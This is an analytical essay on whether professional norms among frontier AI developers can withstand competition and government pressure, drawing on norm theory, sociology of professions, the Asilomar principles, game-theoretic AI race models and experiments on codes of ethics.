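# Whether shared professional norms among AI developers can resist competitive and political pressure

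## What a shared professional norm is, and what AI developers have so far

A professional norm is a rule that members of an occupation follow because they expect their colleagues to follow it too, and to think badly of anyone who does not. For example, doctors keep their patients' secrets, and engineers refuse to sign off on structures they have not checked. The law backs some of these rules, but colleagues do much of the everyday enforcement. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI hope that its developers can hold one another to safety rules in the same way, even under pressure from rivals, investors or governments.

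Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what exactly one is hoping for. People use at least five terms for it, and they mean different things:

- A norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove if they do not. Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, quoted an AI example from Shahar Avin, who studies existential risk: publishing research openly was becoming a norm among industrial labs, and it put pressure on the more secretive ones.
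- A written code is a document in which an organisation sets down rules for its members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, has one.
- An ethos is a set of norms and values that members of an occupation share, teach to newcomers and treat as part of who they are. The organisers of a 2017 AI conference at Asilomar felt the beginnings of one when they wrote, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), of "a palpable sense of shared mission".
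- Safety culture means the habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in daily work. In an AI company it shows the evening before a launch, when an engineer finds an odd test result and has to guess whether her manager will thank her for raising it.
- A profession is an occupation that controls entry, has a binding code and can discipline or expel its members. AI has only proposals for one. An essay in Lawfare argues for turning AI engineers into a profession, partly because independent standards would give them a shield against an employer who wants them to build faster than the standards allow.

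### Bicchieri's account of a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an unusually exact account of what it takes for a norm to exist. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, which reviews a later book of hers, traces it to her work of 2006, and the definition itself stands in a chapter called *The Rules We Live By*. It starts from situations in which people's interests conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating. Call such a situation S, and the group of people P. A rule R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large subset of P, the "conditional followers", fits this description:

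- each of them knows that R exists and applies to S;
- each of them prefers to keep R, provided that (a) she believes enough of P keep it, and (b) she believes enough of P expect her to keep it. For some people (b) is too weak, and they keep the rule only if they also believe that the others want them to and may punish or reward them.

Bicchieri calls (a) an empirical expectation and (b) a normative expectation. The group *follows* the norm when enough of the conditional followers believe their conditions hold.

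So a norm can exist in a group that is not following it. A few hundred researchers could all be willing to delay a dangerous model if the others would, yet none of them delay because each wrongly believes the others wouldn't. Such mistakes are common. Bicchieri cites a survey from Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Private conviction is therefore not enough to change what people do. In another of her examples, bribery is widespread even though many people condemn it and the law forbids it.

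Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm changes. In an example that is not hers, two AI developers can each either finish their safety tests or cut them short to launch first. If both finish, each gets 3. If both cut, each gets 1. If only one cuts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that cares only about these payoffs does better by cutting, whatever the other does. A developer that follows a norm of cooperation most prefers that both finish, then that both cut, then cutting alone, and least prefers finishing alone. If both developers have these preferences, neither choice is always better, because each wants to do what the other does. The dilemma becomes a type of coordination game called an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show it too. Bicchieri argues that when people lose this confidence, they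 return to the original game and act in their own interest.

Her remarks on hidden conduct are directly relevant to AI companies, which do much of their testing out of one another's sight. Where nobody can observe compliance, people can loudly support a rule in public while often deviating from it in private. She suspects that such norms outlast others because the deviation is hidden, and then decay very quickly once people learn how much there was. People can also dodge a norm without breaking it. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull studied, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. A developer that has promised to test every major model could similarly avoid testing the next one by calling it a minor update.

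### What sociologists require of a profession

A profession gives its members means of enforcement that a norm alone lacks. In *Theory and the Professions*, Freidson (1989) describes a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. The old crafts also had this control, but Freidson distinguishes professions by their theoretical knowledge, which members teach in universities. Full-time teachers there do not have to live by practice and can spend their time improving the field. Members also need something close to an exclusive right to perform certain tasks, and usually only members may supervise and judge the work.

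That is a monopoly, and the state will not willingly grant one to people it expects to abuse it. On Freidson's account, this is why professions have codes of ethics and disciplinary procedures, and why they claim to put clients before income. He added that professions rarely, if ever, live up to these claims. In *Professionalism*, Freidson (2001) later compared this arrangement with the market, where consumers are in control, and bureaucracy, where managers are.

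Andrew Abbott instead distinguished professions by their abstract knowledge, which lets an occupation redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine took over alcoholism. Any occupation can get a licence or write an ethics code, he pointed out in a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), giving beauticians and estate agents as examples. *The system of professions*, a review of his book, stresses that professions in his account fight one another for territory.

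Abbott's test measures an occupation's power to take over work from other occupations. AI developers do very well on it, since they have applied one body of abstract methods to translation, medical diagnosis and legal drafting. Whether an occupation's members can hold each other to a rule depends more on Freidson's criteria, and AI development does badly on those. Most of the evidence comes from *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019).

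With some national exceptions, nobody needs a licence to write software, so employers decide who becomes an AI developer. Universities can get software engineering degrees accredited, but developers come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. The ACM and the IEEE, the main association of electrical and electronics engineers, both have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt found them short and theoretical next to the American Medical Association's, with little guidance on particular cases. Discipline is weaker still, because the two associations can expel a member but can't stop that person from returning to the same job. Developers also have no equivalent of the patient to whom a doctor owes a duty, and companies and their employees owe their main legal duty to shareholders.

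Freidson gives another reason for doubt. Professionals can direct their own work when their clients are many, scattered and individually weak, but clients who are few, sophisticated and rich direct much of it themselves. He cited a study of Chicago lawyers by Heinz and Laumann, in which the prestigious corporate lawyers had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs. AI researchers at the leading companies look much more like the corporate lawyers, because they have only a handful of possible employers, all of them powerful.

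Scarce skills do give AI researchers real leverage. Avin told Conn that top researchers were sought after enough to make strong demands about their work, including which projects they take on and how openly they publish. Unlike a profession's leverage, theirs belongs to individuals and lasts only as long as the shortage, and they can just as well use it to negotiate higher salaries.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

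Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles worked in medicine because four conditions supported them, and that AI development had none of the four. He was responding to the hope that principles might work for AI developers as they had for doctors. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics.

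Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and the law backs that aim with a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act in another person's interest). AI developers, their customers and the people a system affects may want quite different things. Mittelstadt acknowledged that hospitals have budgets too, but argued that strict rules protect patients from budget pressure. Little seems to have changed since 2019. Some companies, most prominently Anthropic, now profess a safety mission, but nobody outside a company can enforce a mission it chose for itself. *Two Anthropics*, a blog analysis last updated in August 2026, argues that Anthropic's commercial scale increasingly brings its mission into conflict with revenue, customers and geopolitical competition.

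Medicine also has a long professional history, much of it a record of disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine developed a detailed picture of a good doctor out of such episodes. AI had no such picture in 2019, and Mittelstadt gave reasons to expect slow progress. Developers may never see the harm their choices do, large teams build the systems, and failures can rarely be traced to a single person. AI now has seven more years of history, but still no agreed account of what makes a good AI developer.

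His third item, proven methods for turning principles into practice, has advanced the most. Medicine has ethics committees, review boards and precedents that turn "avoid harm" into a decision about a particular patient. Frontier developers now have safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. These are far more specific than a commitment to fairness or dignity, but it is less clear that they are proven. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic itself judges when the binding triggers apply in version 3.1 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

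The similarity between rivals' frameworks also doesn't show that they share a norm, because, as *Two Anthropics* points out, pressure from regulators could explain it equally well. On Bicchieri's definition, a company that publishes a framework to satisfy a regulator, and would do so whatever its rivals did, is not following a norm, and it would have no reason to continue without the regulator.

Accountability, the last of the four, has changed more for companies than for individual developers. Regulators now take an interest in AI companies. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise, but a developer who ignores every professional code still risks only losing their current job. Licensing developers of high-risk systems, as Mittelstadt wanted, is still only a proposal.

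One can fairly object that his target was broader than the hope discussed here. He was writing about every kind of AI, from insurance pricing to criminal sentencing, and about contested ideals such as fairness. A rule against releasing a model before finishing its safety tests is narrower, and far fewer companies would have to agree on it. His points about contested concepts and the variety of the field are therefore somewhat weaker here, but his points about duty and discipline still apply in full.

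### The Asilomar principles

The best-known attempt to state a common ethos came two years before Mittelstadt wrote. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered leading figures from universities and industry at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports into a list of principles, surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list. Small groups at the conference then debated the wording, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list contained 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

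Two of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern how developers should treat one another. The research culture principle calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. Under the race avoidance principle, teams should cooperate actively so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. The principles have since collected 5,720 signatures. About a third of the first 3,542 signatories (1,200) were AI or robotics researchers. The California Legislature later took up the text in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023).

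Everyone Conn interviewed about the research culture principle agreed with it, but nearly everyone named an obstacle. Susan Craw, a computer scientist, thought it would work better in universities than in companies, which depend on competitive advantage. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubted that all governments would cooperate. John Havens, who ran the IEEE's AI ethics initiative, wanted to know the next step. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, questioned whether an AI community existed that could have a culture, since he saw programmers, roboticists, statisticians and others grouped together without a common identity.

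The psychologist Joshua Greene made the best case for the exercise. He conceded that the principles had no legal force, but said the point was to get people committed "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". This is sensible because norms are easier to build while following them requires no sacrifice, but it also made the 90% vote an easy test. In Bicchieri's terms, the vote and the signatures are evidence of normative expectations. Participants learned that their colleagues thought they ought to cooperate, but very little about what those colleagues would do with a rival a month behind them. The empirical expectation, the belief that others will comply, has to come from watching them do it. Even in 2017, AI builders already had plenty of reason to race, as Conn (2017) remarked in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*

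### The frontier developers and their staff

The companies whose conduct matters most are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. The technical staff at these companies are mostly machine-learning researchers and software engineers, alongside people who work on safety, security and policy.

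The small number of AI developers should make a shared norm easier to sustain. Bicchieri expects practically every member of a small group with its own norm to be a conditional follower, and a few companies can watch each other more easily than a few thousand could. But a single holdout is also a large fraction of such a small group.

The people who care most about safety also disagree about whether to work at frontier developers. The forum post always advises engineers who ask against joining one, arguing that these companies speed up dangerous capabilities and that none is on course to make them safe. The usual reply appeals to the replacement effect, in which another engineer, perhaps a less careful one, takes the job that the first declines. Both sides may have a point, but if the first view persuades the most worried engineers, the companies lose the colleagues most likely to object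 when someone cuts corners.

Others object to developers setting these norms. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* contrasts the lenient treatment of AI companies with the strong pressure from the scientific elite and the quick international reaction faced by He Jiankui, the scientist at the centre of the scandal over editing the human germline. On this view, leniency keeps comparable norms for AI from forming.

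### The claim in four premises

The hope that professional norms can keep AI development safe under pressure depends on four premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones. A norm that met only the first two would still do some good as long as rivals and governments put no pressure on it.

1. Developers share the norm. Enough of the people who build frontier models prefer not to cut corners on safety if others refrain too, and they believe that the others do refrain and expect the same of them. Signing a statement does not establish this.

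2. The norm governs their conduct. When keeping it costs a launch date, a contract or a job, they mostly keep it, including where nobody outside the company can see.

3. It survives rivals who lack it. Developers who hold the norm go on keeping it while a competitor that does not gains customers, money or staff.

4. It survives a hostile state. When a government orders or pays for what the norm forbids, or punishes a company for refusing, developers go on refusing, and their competitors do not step in to take the work.

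## How competition weakens a norm that everyone holds

Even if the first of the four premises is true, and every frontier developer sincerely shares the norm against cutting corners, competition can leave the norm too weak to change what any of them does. Each company has to choose before it knows what the others will do, and caution puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals are not cautious.

### A worked example

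Two companies are about to release similar models. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or be fast and launch without finishing them. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one is fast, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. If both are fast, each earns 2. Only this last payoff differs from the earlier dilemma between two developers, where it was 1. It is higher here because both products still sell.

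Now give both companies an ethos. Going fast makes their people ashamed, costs them the respect of colleagues elsewhere and upsets their own staff. Call the total cost e, measured in the same units as the earnings. Going fast then pays 4 − e against a careful rival and 2 − e against a fast one, and everything depends on the size of e:

- If e is below 1, the companies are still in a prisoner's dilemma. With e = 0.5, going fast pays 3.5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1.5 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both go fast and end up with 1.5, when they could have had 3.
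- If e is between 1 and 2, they are in an assurance game. With e = 1.5, care pays 3 against a careful rival and speed only 2.5, but against a fast rival speed pays 0.5 and care nothing. Each company wants to match the other.
- If e is above 2, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

An outsider watching two companies with e = 0.5 would see exactly the same behaviour as from two companies with no ethos at all.

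In the middle case, a company's better choice depends on how likely its rival is to be careful. If that probability is p, care has an expected payoff of 3p and speed has one of 2 − e + 2p, so care is better when p is above 2 − e. A company with a stronger ethos therefore needs less trust in its rival. It must be more than 90% sure that the rival will be careful at e = 1.1, more than 50% sure at e = 1.5, and more than 10% sure at e = 1.9.

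More rivals make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that one fast rival is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, and that each rival is careful with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With six rivals, the chance that all of them are careful is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 0.53, and at e = 1.5 a developer still does better by being careful. With seven, the chance falls to 0.48 and the developer no longer does better, even though each rival is as likely to be careful as before. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each already have the other five as rivals.

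The exact tipping point is only rough. Raising e from 1.5 to 1.53 would restore restraint with seven rivals, though with twenty it would have to reach about 1.88. Real companies' choices are also not independent. Companies hire from the same pool and read the same news, so they are more likely to all be careful or all be fast than the multiplication implies.

A rival without the ethos weakens the norm more than an extra rival with it. That rival goes fast whatever the others do, so p falls to 0 and companies with e = 1.5 go fast too. Only companies with e above 2 resist going fast, and they earn nothing for it. The third premise, that the norm survives rivals who lack it, therefore holds only if the ethos is much stronger than the second premise requires.

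### Fear of disaster can do some of the work

Developers may also hold back because they are afraid of what they are building. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, calculates when this fear is enough to deter them. In its model, two sides can each build or refrain from building a superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone, it gets a winner's payoff W unless the AI is misaligned, and then everyone gets the much worse payoff D. Building alone has a lower expected payoff than refraining when the probability of disaster exceeds W / (W + |D|). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

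Above the threshold, the two sides are in an assurance game. One reader objected that the threshold would be higher if decision-makers value winning enormously, as they may if they hope superintelligence would let them live more or less forever. The argument also applies much better to a decision to build superintelligence than to an ordinary model release, where the chance of catastrophe is presumably far smaller and the temptation to cut a test short is more like a prisoner's dilemma.

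Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies that care only about profit. Each can change its speed of development at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and waiting are both possible. Faster safety research and more patient companies make waiting easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add that waiting would be easier still if the companies also cared about society's losses, and an ethos would also help.

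Other papers are much more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. It argues that actors who see coming second as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The key question is what a company believes would happen if it held back. If it believes the disaster would come anyway, fear of the disaster gives it no reason to slow down.

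### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Real companies can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI in which each of n teams picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

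A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team receives 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams. At E = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at E = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

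Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth sE more to it than losing to another team. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(nE). If that value is above 1, teams choose total safety.

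If all capabilities are public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/E, the highest level at which the runner-up would have to take too much risk for overtaking to be worthwhile. At E = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that know only their own capability usually fall between these extremes, because the weak ones take risks and the strong ones feel safe.

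Putting µ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, E = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, E = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, E = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. A shared ethos could reduce enmity, which the model calls E, because developers who trust one another's values should mind less if another team wins. Lowering E from 1 to 0.5 nearly halves the risk for two teams whose capabilities are public.

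### Knowing what rivals can do and what they intend

Some openness can still help developers trust one another, so this result does not justify keeping everything secret. The teams in the model know one another's aims and work out the equilibrium, so they never have to wonder whether a rival is trustworthy. In an assurance game, whether rivals are trustworthy is the main thing a company needs to know. At e = 1.5 in the worked example, evidence that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the best choice from fast to careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies can win one another's cooperation by being open about their intentions and actions. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy can hinder trust.

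A developer has more reason to hold back when it learns that a competitor has delayed a launch to finish its tests, and more reason to rush when it learns that the competitor's next model is three weeks from overtaking its own. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because rivals can also use a detailed report on a model's dangerous capabilities to judge how good the model is.

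There is also a case for openness about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh modeled companies whose internal progress stays hidden until they release a product. The longer it stays hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival notices and responds, and the more tempting it becomes to stop waiting. Their result differs from the 2013 one mainly because their companies can keep reacting to each other, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level only once. Competition between frontier developers has so far consisted of one release after another, which is closer to the 2026 model. If developers came to believe that a final, decisive release was close, the 2013 result would become more relevant.

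### The five factors

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, listed five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Companies cooperate in this sense when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they can still compete in everything else. Four of the factors correspond to the four payoffs in the worked example, and the fifth is p. At e = 1.5, a company needs p above 1/2 to cooperate. The last column gives the change in each payoff that would lower this threshold to 1/3.

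| Factor | Meaning | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident that the other will be careful | None: p itself rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 3 rises to 3.5 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 rises to 0.25 |
| Low advantage | Going fast alone gains less | 4 falls to 3.5 |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste is worth less | 2 falls to 1.75 |

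Low exposure and shared downside require only half as large a change in payoffs as the others. At p = 1/3, the rival is twice as likely to be fast as careful, so the payoffs for facing a fast rival have twice the weight of those for facing a careful one. When trust is low, protecting a careful company from the consequences of being let down helps more than rewarding mutual care.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives everyday examples of low exposure and low advantage. To sell in the European Union, electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder, so a company that complied had little to fear in that market from one that did not. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, since its connector would not fit most devices. Neither example depends much on the companies' ethos, because a regulator closed the market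 in the first and the product would have been of little use in the second.

The factors affect one another. A company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and distrust spreads the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can keep a misunderstanding from causing escalating distrust. They also point out that companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate than companies that do so only once, because they can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. Very rapid progress would weaken this incentive, since a company that expects to have a permanent lead by next year has little reason to fear later retaliation.

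### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how market structure affects safety. In the paper, companies divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

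They also find a critical market size above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In smaller markets, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether it had taken part or not, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is consistent with company leaders sincerely warning about AI while investing billions in it. It also suggests that even fully convincing developers of the danger might not restrain them in a crowded market.

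Giving companies more resources always brings AGI forward. It also raises the risk when the number of companies is above the critical size, but with fewer companies, some of the extra money goes to safety and the risk can fall. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a market with many companies but increase it in a market with few.

In the model, if a company with a strong ethos can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Making that commitment credible is difficult because rivals can't inspect an ethos directly. They have to judge the company by its conduct, including whether it kept its earlier promises.

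### The 2026 race experiment

All of these models rest on assumptions about how companies respond to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people respond. They recruited 471 participants online to play companies in two-player technology races, and analysed data from 338 of them, from 172 pairs.

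In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But unsafe moves increased the risk that a winner would lose everything. For a player who never played safe, this risk reached a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

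Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, making unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both groups. How much risk a person accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their moves either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, made unsafe moves 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups of about a third of a standard deviation.

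The rival's last move did predict unsafe moves. In one of the main regressions, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. We would expect this from people in an assurance game, who match what they see.

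However, the finding comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed, and it is sensitive to the method. In the full version of the main regression, the odds increase by a factor of about 1.9 for a player whose own last move was safe. The regression they registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, gives a factor of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may be that some pairs took more risks than others.

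The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After two safe moves, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, a lead did not reduce unsafe play.

The experiment also lacked much of what matters for a professional norm. The players were strangers who could earn a few pounds. They had no shared training or reputation to protect, and the setback hurt only the winner, not the public. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased their risk-taking. It modestly supports the idea that people's caution depends on what their rivals do, but provides little evidence about how much an ethos would change that.

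### Replacement and selection

Dziuda's remark about participating anyway applies the replacement effect to companies instead of engineers. The LessWrong post summarises the usual argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China.

How much this weakens the norm depends on what the norm is about. If people are careful only to prevent harm, the penalty e shrinks as it becomes more likely that someone else will do what they refuse to do. Suppose e would be 1.5 if refusing fully prevented the harm. With a 50% chance that someone else will do the same thing anyway, e falls to 0.75, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If people care about their own part in the harm, e stays at 1.5. A doctor who refuses to help interrogate someone under torture may feel just as strongly after learning that another doctor is available. People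 who judge actions by their consequences sometimes call this attitude self-indulgent, but a group whose members hold it is harder to pressure.

Replacement is also rarely complete. The substitute may be slower, less skilled or more expensive, especially when experienced researchers are scarce. A company that enters a race also adds a competitor, and in the Bueno de Mesquita model more competitors lead to more haste, so entering can do more harm than the company's replacement would have done. A credibly cautious entrant may be an exception, because in the model cautious public projects can improve matters in some circumstances.

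A norm can also disappear from an industry without anybody giving it up. If fast companies earn more, they can raise more money, buy more chips and hire more people. Askell and colleagues observed that the first company to succeed may secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its competitors. If two companies start at the same size, and the fast one triples every year while the careful one only doubles, the careful company's share of their combined size falls from half to 16% after four years. Its staff may hold the norm as firmly as before, but they build a much smaller share of the technology.

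Hiring can have a similar effect within a company, since the average e of its staff falls when the most worried engineers leave or don't join. Careful companies may attract careful people, which would concentrate the ethos in a few places and thin it elsewhere. That could be worse than spreading it evenly if one fast rival is enough to undermine restraint.

Selection doesn't always favour recklessness, though. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated their game with players who copy strategies that earn more. With strong selection and a maximum risk of 10%, always playing unsafe came to dominate. At 60%, the most successful strategy was to open with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to open with a safe move and then copy. So carefulness can spread if careless players bear the harm from their own accidents, although playing safe regardless of what the opponent did was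 never the most successful strategy.

### Whether safety sells

An obvious reply is that customers want safe products. Nobody pays much for a car without working brakes, as OpenAI put it in 2019. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers and its reputation, face lawsuits and provoke regulation. These losses make going fast less attractive, just as the ethos does in the worked example. If going fast lowers a company's payoff by 0.5 through shame and another 0.7 through lost sales, the total of 1.2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, though the company would still need to be more than 80% sure that its rival will not go fast. Competition can then even favour care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, accepts that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

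The reply works best for faults that buyers notice. A coding assistant that deletes files will lose customers quickly. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why the reply works less well for other faults. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and the company itself may be unable to. Many of the people harmed are not customers, so their losses don't show up in sales. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, so the company has no financial reason to take the full cost into account. And if a sudden leap in capability gave a company an overwhelming advantage, its reward would hardly depend on customers.

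*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites recommendation algorithms as a case where healthy competition failed to prevent harm. The example is not clear-cut, since people keep using addictive feeds partly because they like them. The market gives customers what they want, at some cost to themselves and others. This shows that a product can satisfy customers and still do harm, which is a different problem from a hidden defect that might cause a catastrophe.

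The comparison with pharmaceuticals is more useful. Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If they are right, safety is a commercial advantage mainly where other institutions have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them, and that advantage can't replace those institutions.

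### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that being first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the advantage of being first. If so, developers have less reason to hurry, and a modest ethos may be enough.

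The models also assume that safety work only slows progress. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, one reader suggested that teams may need some safety work just to build an AI that functions in the real world. Another proposed adding a government regulator. Most of the models leave out governments, which could penalise haste as regulators or demand it as customers.

The difference between careful and fast development is also much clearer in a payoff table than in a company. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in safety without realising it, and that rivals may disagree about whether someone has kept an agreement. If a developer shortens its tests from eight weeks to six, it may think it is still being careful while its competitor sees a defection and responds, so the norm can break down without anyone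 intending to break it.

More importantly for a professional norm, the models represent each company as a single person. The researcher who would be ashamed to skip a test is often not the executive who sets the launch date, and the investors who gain from an early launch may feel no shame. A company's e therefore depends on whose discomfort affects its decisions. A strong ethos among the workforce may have little effect if managers can ignore it, but even a fairly weak one may be enough if the people who hold it are hard to replace and willing to refuse.

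## Whether codes, oaths and stated values change what people do at work

The models of competition treat the strength of a company's ethos as given. Professional societies and companies try to strengthen it, mostly through codes of ethics, oaths and statements of values. If such a document makes people more ashamed of cutting corners, it raises the penalty e in the worked example. A few experiments offer some evidence on whether documents do this.

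### Showing developers a code of ethics

The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Both groups then went through 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

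The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43%) and 21 of the 56 who did not (38%) were willing to write software that evades a test.

With groups of this size, the margin of error on that comparison is about 19 percentage points either way, so a code that lowered the share by ten points could still have produced these answers. In some of the other dilemmas, the code had little room to improve people's choices. For example, only 11 of the 105 professionals would have copied their employer's data onto a personal drive to work at home. The control group had also received an ethical message, so the experiment compared a detailed code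 with a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

The experiment also left out most of what makes people follow a professional code, because the participants had no colleagues who had read the same code and would think badly of them for ignoring it. Reading a document alone at a computer does little to create the expectations about other people that norms in Bicchieri's sense depend on. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that giving developers a code achieves little by itself, but almost no evidence about codes that colleagues enforce.

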